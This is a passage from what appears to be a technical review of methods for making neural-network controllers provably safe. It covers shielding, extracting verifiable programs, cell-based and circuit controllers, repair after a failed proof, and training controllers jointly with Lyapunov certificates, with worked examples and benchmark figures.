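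The shield guarantees safety only with a certain probability. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, it allows a failure probability of 0.0001 at each step. This adds up to at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps, so a run is safe with probability at least 0.9. The guarantee holds only if the learned model's error estimates are accurate and the true distribution of states is close to Gaussian. Early in training the estimates were inaccurate, and violations occurred in some tasks.

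On Hopper, the shield overrode the network at every step, so the robot never fell but also never hopped. It collected its 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward. The backup was a linear controller designed around a standing posture, and it could not bring a hopping robot safely back to rest. Goodall concludes that systems like this may need richer or learned backup controllers.

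Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned backup. They first prove that a simple linear controller can hold the system inside a small base set around a state of rest. They then train a neural network to reach the base set from as far away as possible. A run that reaches it safely after N steps scores βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1, and a run that fails scores 0. With β = 0.99, a run that takes 10 steps scores 0.90 and one that takes 50 scores 0.61, so training favours fast recoveries.

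This second network needs no verification because a simulation checks it at every decision, as with Bastani's recovery policy. A better backup enlarges the set of states from which recovery is possible, which gives the main network more freedom to act. In a test on a simple vehicle with three state variables, the learned set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set in one cross-section. Yun and colleagues computed the largest set numerically for comparison.

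The shield also intervenes more gently, by adjusting the network's action instead of choosing between two actions. It calculates how a change in the present action would alter the safety margins along the backup's simulated path. Each margin may shrink, but only at a limited rate, which falls to zero as the margin does. These conditions are linear inequalities in the action, so the shield can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one the network proposed. The operation is differentiable, so the network can train with the shield in place and learn to work within its limits.

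In the main test, a quadrotor with 10 state variables flew a vertical loop under a ceiling. The ideal loop peaks at 3.5 metres and the ceiling is at 3 metres, so the quadrotor has to flatten its path. Yun and colleagues trained ten controllers and ran each 1,000 times, and none crossed the ceiling. The typical position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres when a hand-designed backup replaced the learned one and 1.99 metres with model predictive shielding. A controller trained without a shield but with heavy penalties for touching the ceiling had an error of 1.14 metres and still crossed the ceiling in 0.1% of runs.

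The gain from the learned backup was largest near the ceiling, where it could recover from 69% of the relevant states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed backup.

A controller trained with a shield still needs it after training. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield from the finished quadrotor controllers, no run was safe, because the networks had learned to rely on its corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues had already warned that a shielded learner may keep proposing unsafe actions. Adding the shield only after training kept every run safe but raised tracking errors by 41% to 45%.

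The backup adds a modest amount of computation. On one graphics processor, the backup took 40 minutes to train, the main network took just under 13 hours, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities and raised the time per decision to 0.82 milliseconds. The computation needed to simulate the backup grows at most as the cube of the number of state variables, so the method avoids the exponential growth that comes with using a grid.

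The guarantee for model predictive shielding assumes exactly known dynamics without noise, a control loop that runs fast enough, and a simulation that checks the backup controller's path at closely spaced moments. These assumptions can fail even in simulation, where the three-variable vehicle broke the safety limits in 2.2% of runs with shielding. Bastani's theorem rules out such violations when its assumptions hold.

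## Restricting or repairing the controller so that it can be verified

A shield has to run beside the network for as long as the system operates, and a network trained with a shield may be unsafe without it. Deploying a controller that has its own safety proof can avoid both problems. The system then does not have to predict the next state at run time or switch to a backup in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the proof applies to the function that chooses the actions. Large networks are hard to verify, however, so the controller needs a form that verifiers can handle. Researchers either build that form into training or extract it from a trained network, and some now repair controllers at the places where verification fails.

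### Turning a network into a short program

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted short programs from trained networks. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program returns the action

−12.05η − 5.87ω.

The formula is easy to read. The further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls, the harder the controller pushes it back.

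The method uses the network only as an oracle, so it needs the network's actions but not its weights. A search starts with every coefficient of the program at zero. It shifts the coefficients in a random direction and in the opposite direction, simulates both versions, and scores each by how closely its actions match the network's, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. It then moves the coefficients towards the better version. Because the simulated states come from runs of the program, the search also corrects the program in states that it would reach only through its own mistakes.

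Imitating a neural network can make it easier to find a simple controller that is safe. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear control program directly for a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced a safe program, despite much tuning, but imitating a network quickly did. Imitation does not always work, though, as Xiong and Jagannathan's failed imitations of a pendulum controller showed.

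The proof uses a barrier function, which Zhu and colleagues restrict to polynomials, usually of degree 4. If the dynamics are also polynomial, the barrier conditions become polynomial inequalities that a convex solver can handle efficiently. The states where the barrier function is zero or less form an *invariant*, a set that the closed loop never leaves. One linear program often cannot keep the system safe from every starting state, so a CEGIS loop covers the starting states piece by piece:

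1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet, and draw a region around it that is large enough to include all the starting states.
2. Fit a linear program to the network for that region and look for an invariant.
3. If the solver finds an invariant, add it and its program to the list. If not, halve the radius of the region and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the invariants together cover every starting state. Otherwise return to step 1.

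The Duffing oscillator, which resembles a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, needed two pieces. Its position x and velocity y follow

ẋ = y and ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a,

where a is the action. It starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The invariant for the first program, a = 0.39x − 1.41y, left out the starting state (2.249, 2). The loop therefore fitted a second program around that state, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant covered the rest. The finished controller uses the first program inside the first invariant and the second program elsewhere. Each program keeps the state inside its own invariant, so the state never leaves the two sets combined.

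The loop may never end, because the regions can keep shrinking. But it ended on all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks, which have 2 to 18 state variables. It took 41 seconds to 20 minutes, and no controller needed more than four programs. The proofs apply to simplified equations, which use Taylor approximations for non-polynomial terms and short discrete steps in place of continuous motion.

Whether the solver finds an invariant, and how quickly, depends heavily on the invariant's degree. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For a platoon of eight cars, with 16 variables, the solver took 3 minutes at degree 2 and 9 minutes at degree 4, and timed out at degree 8.

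On all 15 benchmarks, the program alone took more steps to settle the system than the network did with the program as its shield. The median increase was 36%, but the program took 2.8 times as many steps on the cart-pole and 3.5 times as many on a self-driving task. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the network and use the program as a shield, which adds between 2% and 21% to the running time.

For an engineer who can accept slower control, a verified program has the advantage of being quick to replace. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 0.15 metres, the loop produced a new verified program in 4 minutes, whereas training a network of the size they used in that experiment took at least 25 minutes.

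### Optimising against the verifier's output

When the solver finds no invariant, this loop tries a smaller region, but the failure does not show how to change the program. *Verification-Guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) uses the failed verification to improve the controller.

Their controllers are also programs, made of linear controllers joined by if-then-else conditions. One such program steers a Van der Pol oscillator, a system with two state variables, to a small target within 6 seconds while avoiding an obstacle. One linear controller pushes the state away from the obstacle, and a second then brings it to the target. The program worked in extensive simulations, but verification failed because the over-approximated reachable sets kept growing and the last one did not fit inside the target.

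Ordinary counterexamples may not help in such a case, because CEGIS needs a state from which the controller really fails, and there may be none. Even a real violation can go undetected in training if it happens between two control steps, because reinforcement learning samples the state only at those steps.

Wang and Zhu therefore measure failure on the computed sets. Suppose the state has to end between −0.05 and 0.05. If every real trajectory ends below 0.04 but the computed set extends to 0.08, simulation shows no error, but their measure gives 0.03. For a whole run, the *correctness loss* is the largest amount by which any computed set violates a safety limit or the final set extends outside the target. A loss of zero means the controller passes verification.

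Training then reduces this loss directly. The reachability analyser, Flow*, does not provide gradients, so the method perturbs the controller's parameters in random directions, runs the analyser on each perturbed controller, and moves towards the ones with a lower loss. The loss falls when the controller becomes safer or easier to analyse, for example because it pulls neighbouring trajectories together and so keeps the computed sets small.

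Each update requires several runs of the analyser, so the method is practical only if a run is fast. This is the main reason for using programs instead of networks. Wang and Zhu obtained verified controllers on all 14 of their benchmarks. Seven passed at the first attempt, and the other seven took between 2 and 196 seconds of work to pass. The final check took less than 10 seconds on 12 of the 14.

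They also trained neural networks for the same tasks and ran two verifiers on them, ReachNN* and Verisig. On four benchmarks, neither tool could verify the network. On adaptive cruise control, checking the program took 5.6 seconds and checking the network took 25 minutes. The program was slower to check only on mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The verifiers date from 2019 and 2020, so a comparison with current tools would probably be closer.

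The sets of starting states are very small. For the oscillator they form a square 0.02 wide, so covering a square 1 wide would take 2,500 such proofs. The correctness loss also leaves out the reward, so this stage of training can lower the return unnoticed. Wang and Zhu cite earlier work in which such programs matched the returns of neural networks, but they do not measure how their own loop affects the return.

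### One action for each cell

A few linear pieces cannot express everything that a network can. Another restriction keeps the network but divides the state space into cells and has the network output a single action for each. The verifier then runs the network once per cell and treats the output as a constant, so it never has to bound the network's output over a region. The size of the network therefore hardly affects how much computation the proof needs.

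*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) starts with large cells and divides them as needed. During training, the network receives the lower and upper limits of the current cell instead of the exact state, so it gives the same action everywhere in the cell. Another program then works out how the system can move between cells. For each cell, it applies the chosen action to all the states inside, draws a box around the possible next states, and records a move to every cell that the box overlaps.

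In the mountain-car task, for example, take the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the action adds 0.001 to the velocity. The next position is the old position plus the velocity, so it lies between 0 and 0.22. Gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0021 to 0.0025, depending on the slope, so the next velocity lies between −0.0015 and 0.019. If all cells were the same size, the resulting box of possible next states would overlap four of them.

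The result is a finite graph, on which a *model checker* can test requirements in temporal logic, such as "the car eventually reaches the top". If a requirement fails, the method halves the cells where it fails and resumes training on the smaller cells. It splits cells only along the variables that the requirement mentions, which limits the number of cells but may not help when the imprecision comes from another variable.

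The failures can be false alarms. A real trajectory might enter a cell only at one end, while the recorded move to the next cell starts only from the other end. The graph joins the two moves into a route that the system can never follow. Jin and colleagues split the cells without checking whether a failure is real, which requires extra rounds of training.

They tested the method on 16 combinations of a network and a requirement, drawn from six control tasks, and verified all 16. For conventionally trained networks, the verifier Verisig 2.0 succeeded on 8. This comparison needs care because Verisig 2.0 does not support the requirement in six of the other eight cases. In the last two it gave no answer, and simulation showed that those networks broke the requirement.

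The figures for network size are stronger evidence. On mountain car, going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer increased Verisig's verification time from 46 seconds to more than an hour, while the time for the cell-based controller went from 27 seconds to 29. Conventional verification was faster on one of the simpler systems, taking 5 seconds compared with 89 for the cell-based approach.

Keeping the action fixed within each cell did not noticeably reduce performance. In ten comparisons with conventional training, the cell-based controllers had higher returns in four, equal returns in four and lower returns in two. Their returns also fell more slowly when Jin and colleagues added moderate noise to the measured state, because a slightly wrong measurement is often in the same cell as the true state.

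Jin and colleagues calculate the limits of each box with numerical optimisers from SciPy, a general scientific library. These optimisers can miss the true maximum or minimum, and a box that is too small would make the proof unsound. The number of cells is also a problem, as with any grid, and Jin and colleagues recommend simple box-shaped cells only for systems with few variables.

### Circuits trained by gradient descent

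Trainify imposes its cells on an ordinary network, whereas *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) builds them into the controller's design. A *differentiable weightless controller* has no weights to multiply and consists almost entirely of small lookup tables.

The controller first turns each measurement into a row of bits, one per threshold. A bit is 1 if the measurement has reached its threshold. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1, 1, 0, and so does every other reading from 0 up to 1. All states between the same thresholds form a cell, because they produce the same bits and therefore the same action.

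The bits then pass through layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and stores a 0 or 1 for each of their 64 combinations. The tables in the last layer form one group for each component of the action. The controller counts the 1s in each group and looks up the action that corresponds to the count.

Gradient descent cannot train such a system directly, because a tiny change in a measurement usually leaves every bit the same and occasionally flips one. Kresse and Lampert use substitute gradients, which estimate how the output would change if a table's input bits were different. Training adjusts both the contents of the tables and which bits each table reads. The finished controller is a Boolean circuit, so a proof about the circuit applies to the hardware without any rounding error.

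On five simulated robots, controllers of this kind came close to ordinary networks or slightly exceeded them, with one exception:

| Task | Median return, ordinary network | Median return, weightless controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The restriction can reduce performance substantially, as the 35% loss on HalfCheetah shows, but it often does not, even in a complicated task, as shown by the good result on Humanoid, a simulated human body with many joints. Kresse and Lampert designed these controllers for speed and low energy use, and one decision takes 10 to 30 nanoseconds on a small programmable chip. They proved nothing about how the five robots behave in closed loop, and later proofs are for much smaller systems.

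### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When such a controller fails verification, the ReachECO method traces the failure back to the decision that caused it and changes only the cells involved (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*). Changing only the last action before the violation may not prevent it, because a car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. Retraining changes the controller everywhere, so it can introduce new failures, and repeated rounds are not guaranteed to succeed.

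The method starts with ordinary reachability analysis. At each step it also bounds the states between two decisions and splits every new box along the cell boundaries so that each piece has a single action.

If a box can lead to an unsafe state, the method looks for another action that would keep the system safe for one more step. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that makes two safe steps possible, then three, and so on. An action can lead to several boxes, each of which needs its own safe action, so the search branches.

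For example, suppose that a car's controller chooses an action once a second. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is closing on a slower vehicle at 20 metres per second. The controller keeps the car's speed constant at gaps of 50, 30 and 10 metres, and the car then crashes.

- At 10 metres, full braking covers 17.5 metres in the next second, so a crash is unavoidable.
- At 30 metres, the search needs two safe steps. Braking leaves a gap of 12.5 metres after one second and zero after two, so this is also too late.
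- At 50 metres, the search needs three safe steps. Braking leaves gaps of 32.5, 20 and 12.5 metres, so this is the decision to change.

States from which failure is unavoidable form the *losing set*. In the example, the method can add the states at 10 and 30 metres to a list of known losing states, so that later searches can reject any action that leads to them without exploring further.

The repairs also have to be compatible. Two failures may pass through the same cell, and one may require steering left there and the other right. ReachECO therefore keeps every safe continuation it finds and passes them to a constraint solver. The solver chooses one action per cell so that every failure has a safe continuation, keeping actions close to the original ones where possible. If no choice works, the method goes back further in time for some of the conflicting failures. After a repair, it repeats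 the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect, because new actions lead to new states.

The last stage adds a patch to the circuit. The patch detects when the state is in a repaired cell and adds a stored correction to the output. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before.

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about the method:

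- **Soundness.** Any controller that it returns is safe in the model, either for the chosen number of steps or for ever if the reachable sets stop spreading.
- **Termination.** The method always ends, with either a safe controller or the answer "unknown". Each successful repair rules out the controller that has just failed, and a finite number of cells and actions allows only a finite number of controllers. The proof assumes that the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists.
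- **Relative completeness.** If some controller with the same cells passes the verifier's own test, and the search considers the actions that this controller would take, the method returns a safe controller.

Guaranteed termination is an advantage over CEGIS loops, which can run for ever, but the search may still take far too long. Two possible actions in each of 300 cells already allow more controllers than there are atoms in the observable universe. The word "relative" also matters, because the search can return "unknown" even when a safe controller exists. The boxes may be too loose for the verifier to prove that controller safe, or the search may consider too few actions to find it.

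### Repairs in three tasks

The first test was a cruise control that follows a lead car moving at constant speed. The state has two variables, the gap and the relative speed. Before repair, each of five trained controllers crashed in between 12% and 33% of its 1,000 test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe indefinitely from starting states covering about 96% of the region where a crash is avoidable and the gap is under 100 metres.

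The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Nearly all the gain probably comes from avoiding the penalty of 2,000 for a crash. If each run with a crash scored about −2,000, the runs without one already averaged between 3,776 and 3,967 before repair, depending on the controller. The averages after repair are within 1% of these figures. The repairs therefore seem to have removed the crashes with almost no loss of reward in ordinary driving.

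These rewards come from repairs in which the method received the exact losing set in advance. For most systems nobody knows this set. The time for verification and repair depended heavily on such knowledge, as tests with starting gaps up to 30 metres show:

| Information and actions available to the search | Average time |
|---|---|
| Crash states only, 11 possible actions | 163 seconds |
| The same, with a growing list of losing states | 29 seconds |
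| The same, starting from a partial list computed beforehand | 11 seconds |
| Crash states and a growing list, full braking as the only new action | 5 seconds |
| Exact losing set | 3 seconds |

With gaps up to 100 metres, the search sometimes had to look ahead 11 steps or more, which was infeasible with 11 actions. It succeeded in 19 seconds when full braking was the only new action, and in 2 seconds with the exact losing set. Knowing that braking is the right response is therefore almost as useful as knowing the losing set, and engineers more often know the right response.

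The model's brakes make the problem easier than on a real road. The relative speed can change at 100 metres per second squared, more than ten times what ordinary brakes achieve. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car can cancel a closing speed of 30 metres per second in 3 decisions. At 5 metres per second squared, it would need 60 decisions, and the search would have to go back much further.

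Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other ways of repairing a cruise control, for gaps up to 100 metres. Some of the alternatives start from ordinary networks with ReLU units, so the comparison is not exact:

| Method | Exact losing set given | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 seconds | 8% |
| Retraining the circuit on its failures | Yes | Yes | 25 seconds | 97% |
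| Retraining a ReLU network on its failures | Yes | Yes | 29 minutes | 48% |
| Adding patches to a ReLU network | Yes | No | 88 seconds | 1% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 seconds | 13% |
| Further reinforcement learning on a ReLU network | No | No | 47 seconds | 41% |

Retraining changed the circuit's action in almost every state, which supports the argument for local repair. The patched ReLU network changed even less than ReachECO's controllers, but it has no proof because the available verifier does not support its altered structure. Further reinforcement learning never eliminated crashes from starting states near the losing set.

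In the second task, Docking2D, a spacecraft approaches a docking point and must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The task has four state variables and needs more than 850 steps. No tool in the field's 2025 competition could verify the whole set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues used a larger set and verified three controllers, each in 15 to 65 minutes. One controller needed no repair, and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third had broken the speed limit in 24% of test runs and needed changes in 3,309 of roughly 690 million cells.

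Here the method had no losing set, but a hand-designed guide that steered towards the docking point at 0.15 metres per second supplied the new actions. The guarantee also covers only runs that begin in the chosen starting set. The controller that needed no repair still failed in 4.4% of test runs that started on a circle of radius 130 metres around the docking point, and most of that circle lies outside the set.

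The third task, Car2D, also has four state variables and requires a car to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO took 42 seconds to produce a controller that passed, and it changed only 39 cells.

The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. The original controller may have had a real fault there that was too rare for 1,000 runs to reveal, or the boxes may have been loose enough to include collisions that could never happen. Kresse and colleagues do not determine which. This makes little difference to someone who needs a proof, because the repaired controller is safe in the model either way and its behaviour barely changes. However, it makes the number of repaired cells a poor measure of how dangerous the original controller was.

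Looser boxes lead to more unnecessary repairs, and Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are fairly coarse. They chose simple box calculations that run quickly on a graphics processor, and they had to derive these separately for each task. Unlike Trainify's, the calculations allow for rounding errors, so they remain sound. Tighter boxes would reduce the number of unnecessary repairs but would not remove the limit on the number of variables. None of the three repaired systems has more than four variables, and nobody has yet produced a proof of this kind for a task as large as Humanoid.

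## Training a neural controller together with its proof

The controllers in the previous section had to take a special form, such as a short program or a set of cells with one action each. Joint training uses an ordinary neural network as the controller and trains a certificate, usually a Lyapunov function, alongside it. Training can adjust the certificate to fit the controller, and can change the controller in states where no certificate would fit. The finished controller needs no shield at run time, and a Lyapunov proof covers an unlimited time horizon.

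The main argument for this approach is the size of the regions it can certify. Engineers often stabilise a system with a linear-quadratic regulator, which works well near the target but may fail further away. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) compares such regulators with jointly trained networks. For a pendulum, the regulator's certified region covered 23% of the states considered, and the network's covered 72%. For a test system with three state variables, the figures were 0.12% and 40%.

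The networks are small, though. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses controllers with eight neurons in each hidden layer. For its quadrotors, the certificate is a quadratic function with learned coefficients rather than a neural network.

### Training through known equations

Many of these controllers are trained without a reward or trial and error, so they do not come from reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. The designer writes down the equations of motion, and training differentiates through the certificate, the dynamics and the controller to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the energy V at the next state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead treat the dynamics as unknown and estimate from sampled runs which actions raise the return.

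The methods still apply to controllers trained with reinforcement learning, because a verifier needs only the finished network and a model of the system. Some methods also start joint training from such a controller, according to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the α,β-CROWN tutorial.

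Joint training aims to make the system settle at a target from as many starting states as possible, rather than to maximize a reward the designer is free to choose. A controller that meets this aim may still be slow or waste energy. Set-based reinforcement learning, covered in the section on performance, keeps the reward and trains on whole sets of states.

### Requiring the energy to fall only where it matters

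*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) was an early version of joint training. A general-purpose solver for inequalities over real numbers searched for counterexamples during training and supplied the final proof. According to *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the method worked poorly on systems with more than two state variables. Its pendulum controller could also apply eight times the maximum torque gravity exerts on the pendulum, which makes the task much easier. Li and colleagues later found that the controller's action at the target state would not hold the system there, so the target was not an equilibrium and the guarantee was unsound.

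In 2021 Dai and colleagues replaced the solver with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation that represents each ReLU exactly with a variable that is either 0 or 1. This scaled better, but they had to approximate the dynamics with linear pieces. In 2023 Wu and colleagues trained and verified a controller for the cart-pole, which has four variables. They also reported a result for a planar aircraft with six variables, but Yang and colleagues found that the check had missed part of the region, and the training failed once they corrected the check.

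All three methods required the energy V to fall everywhere in a chosen box B. They then looked for the largest set of the form V(x) < c that fits inside B, and certified only that set. Much of the work therefore went into proving that the energy falls in states outside the certified set.

Yang and colleagues require the condition only inside the level set that they want to certify. For every x in B,

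if V(x) < ρ, then V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

This is the level-set condition from the first section, where κ is the minimum fraction by which V must fall at each step. It guarantees convergence from every state in the box where V is below ρ.

In the one-dimensional example from that section, the loop was g(x) = x/2 + x² and V(x) = x². The old condition fails on the box from −1 to 1 because x = 0.8 moves to 1.04. The new condition holds on the same box with ρ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, because it applies only to states between −0.447 and 0.447.

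The certified region can also be larger, because it no longer has to be a level set that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system whose two variables shrink by 10% at each step, with V equal to the squared distance from the target. If the box is a square 2 units wide, the older methods certify the largest disc inside it, which has an area of 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which has an area of 4.

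For harder systems, no proof is found without the change. Yang and colleagues tried the old condition on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, and a search always found counterexamples. The box was so large that it probably contained states from which the controller could not recover, however long it was trained.

The new condition is also easier to check, because a verifier can skip any part of the box where V is guaranteed to be at least ρ, without examining the controller or the dynamics there.

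### How the training works

Yang and colleagues choose formulas for the networks that guarantee part of the proof. With the target at zero, one of their certificates is V(x) = xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, where R is a matrix learned in training and ε is a small positive number. This equals ε‖x‖² + ‖Rx‖², so it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else for any R. They also shift the controller's output so that its action at the target always holds the system there.

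The rest of the condition goes into a loss. Let D(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x), which is positive when the energy does not fall enough, and let H(x) measure how far the next state lies outside the box. The violation at x is

min{ρ − V(x), max(D(x), 0) + H(x)}.

Suppose ρ = 1, κ = 0.1 and the next state is in the box. If the energy rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then D = 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 and the violation is 0.15. If the energy rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the first term is −0.2, so there is no violation. The starting state is outside the level set, so the proof does not cover it.

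Training can therefore remove a violation either by improving the controller or by raising V(x) above ρ, which pushes the state out of the certified region. The second option could shrink the region to almost nothing. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues choose states that the region should include and add a penalty for each one where V(x) is above ρ.

The training program finds counterexamples with *projected gradient descent*. It starts from many random states, repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and moves it back into the box whenever it leaves. A graphics processor can run many of these searches at once. The slow verifier runs only after training, when it also searches for the largest ρ it can prove.

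The same method works when the controller cannot measure the full state. A third network, called an *observer*, estimates the state from sensor readings, and the proof covers every combination of true state and estimation error. Yang and colleagues verified a controller for a quadrotor that measures only a few lidar distances. The quadrotor has four state variables, each with an estimation error, so the verifier has to search eight dimensions. The lidar readings are capped at 5 metres, and polynomial-based methods cannot represent such a cap. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but not for sensor noise.

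Verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum and 39 seconds for a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. It took 1.1 hours for the quadrotor with full state measurements and 8.9 hours for the one with lidar.

### Why removing counterexamples is not enough

A controller can satisfy the condition everywhere and still take hours to verify, because a verifier works with bounds on a function and not with its exact values. Consider the function

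F(x) = 0.1 + w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x)

for x between −1 and 1, where the two terms come from different neurons. It equals 0.1 for every x and every w, so it is never negative and no search will find a counterexample. But a verifier bounds each neuron separately. The best linear bounds give a minimum of 0.1 − w/2, which for w = 5 is −2.4. For w below 0.2, they prove that F is positive in one pass.

Training on counterexamples does not favour the small w, because the function is the same either way. In this case one cut at x = 0 solves the problem, since each ReLU is linear on either side. A real network has many neurons that switch in different places, and the verifier may need millions of cuts. Yang and colleagues penalise large weights, which helps indirectly.

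*Certified training* uses the bound as the loss. In the example, the loss for w = 5 would be 2.4, and reducing w by 1 would lower it by 0.5, so gradient descent would shrink w until the proof succeeded. This is possible because bound propagation consists of operations that a program can differentiate.

Training with bounds on a network's output comes from image recognition, where researchers wanted classifiers to give the same answer after small changes to an image. Each bound covers only images very close to a single original. A controller needs a guarantee over an entire box of states, and bounds over such a large region are too loose to be useful for training.

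### Splitting the hard regions during training

Shi and colleagues solve this problem by dividing the box during training. Their method is called CT-BaB, for certified training with branch and bound, and its loss is

L = average over regions of [max(ḡ + ε, 0) + λ·max(gᴬ + ε, 0)] + L_extra.

Here ḡ is the verifier's upper bound on the violation in a region, gᴬ is the worst violation a gradient search finds there, and ε is a small margin. The second term quickly removes real counterexamples, so the first can mainly tighten the bounds. The third term, L_extra, lowers V at randomly chosen states whenever too few of them are inside the certified region.

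For the six-variable quadrotor, training starts with a grid of about 46,000 regions. After each pass through them, the program halves every region that it cannot yet verify using the bounds. It tries a cut along each state variable and keeps the one that gives the lowest total loss. Training ends with 29 million regions. A uniform grid with that many cells would divide each variable into only 17 or 18 intervals, so concentrating the small regions where the bounds are loosest matters a great deal.

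At this stage the bounds verify 95.6% of the regions, and α,β-CROWN has to split the others further. Shi and colleagues load the regions from training into the verifier. By default, it would start from the undivided box and choose its cuts by a rule that takes less computation, usually cutting the variable whose interval width times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest. Starting from the training regions does not weaken the proof, because they cover the whole box and the verifier still has to prove the condition on each one.

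The results for the two quadrotors, compared with those of Yang and colleagues, are as follows:

| | Full state, Yang and colleagues | Full state, CT-BaB | Lidar, Yang and colleagues | Lidar, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8.1 minutes | 1.5 hours | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Verification | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Total | 1.24 hours | 1.51 hours | 9.02 hours | 2.8 hours |
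| Volume of certified region | 3.29 | 54.39 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Verification was 80 times faster with the full state and 11 times faster with lidar, and the certified regions were 16 and 164 times larger, respectively. Without reusing the regions, verification of the lidar quadrotor had not finished after 12 hours. With the full state, verification without reuse took 144 seconds, so most of the gain there came from the training.

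The method moves much of the work from verification into training. With the full state, it took slightly longer in total than Yang and colleagues' method but produced a larger region. The advantage is clearer for the lidar quadrotor, because verification took up most of the total time there.

When a system has many dimensions, comparing regions by volume exaggerates the difference in their size. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is on average only 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and one with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is 1.6 times as wide. The larger region for the full-state quadrotor covers only about 1% of the box.

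Training can also fail. When Li and colleagues ran CT-BaB five times on each of several tasks, it succeeded in two runs on a pendulum with a weak motor and in only one on the cart-pole. Shi and colleagues suggest training for longer if verification fails, but they expect that this may not be enough for systems with too many variables.

### Learning where the region of attraction ends

CT-BaB and the method of Yang and colleagues both work in a fixed box, and the certified region cannot extend beyond it. Nobody knows in advance how large the best controller's region of attraction will be, so choosing a good box is partly guesswork. Li and colleagues let the box grow and guide its growth with a special Lyapunov function that Vladimir Zubov introduced.

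Let φ(t, x) be the state at time t when the system starts from x at time 0, with the target at zero. Li and colleagues use

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the distance from the target, raised to the power p, along the whole trajectory. If the system settles quickly enough, the total is finite, and tanh turns it into a number below 1. If the system never settles, the total is infinite and W is 1. The states with W below 1 are therefore exactly the region of attraction.

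A one-variable system makes this concrete. If ẋ = −x + x³, the state settles at 0 from any starting point between −1 and 1, and never settles there from anywhere else. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral has an exact solution, and

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²).

This is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99, and it reaches 1 at the edge of the region. An ordinary Lyapunov function such as x² would also prove stability here, but its values would not show where the edge is.

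To train a network to approximate W, the program needs an estimate of the integral, and simulating every trajectory until it settles would take too long. Li and colleagues use the fact that the total from now on equals the total over the next T seconds plus the total from the state reached then:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀ᵀ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(φ(T, x))).

The network supplies its current estimate for the last term, so the program simulates only T seconds, and T can be as short as 0.01. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate future rewards with the same kind of recursion. The controller also learns as in *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, where one network estimates the future cost and the other learns actions that reduce it. Of the methods in this section, this one is closest to reinforcement learning, although it still uses known dynamics.

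The choice of training states matters as much as the loss. Training only on states outside the current estimate of the region could make the estimate collapse towards the target, while training only on states inside it would give the program no information about how to enlarge it. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient searches to collect one batch of states inside the estimated region and another where W is close to 1. In high-dimensional problems, random sampling would rarely find states inside the region. Even for the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box.

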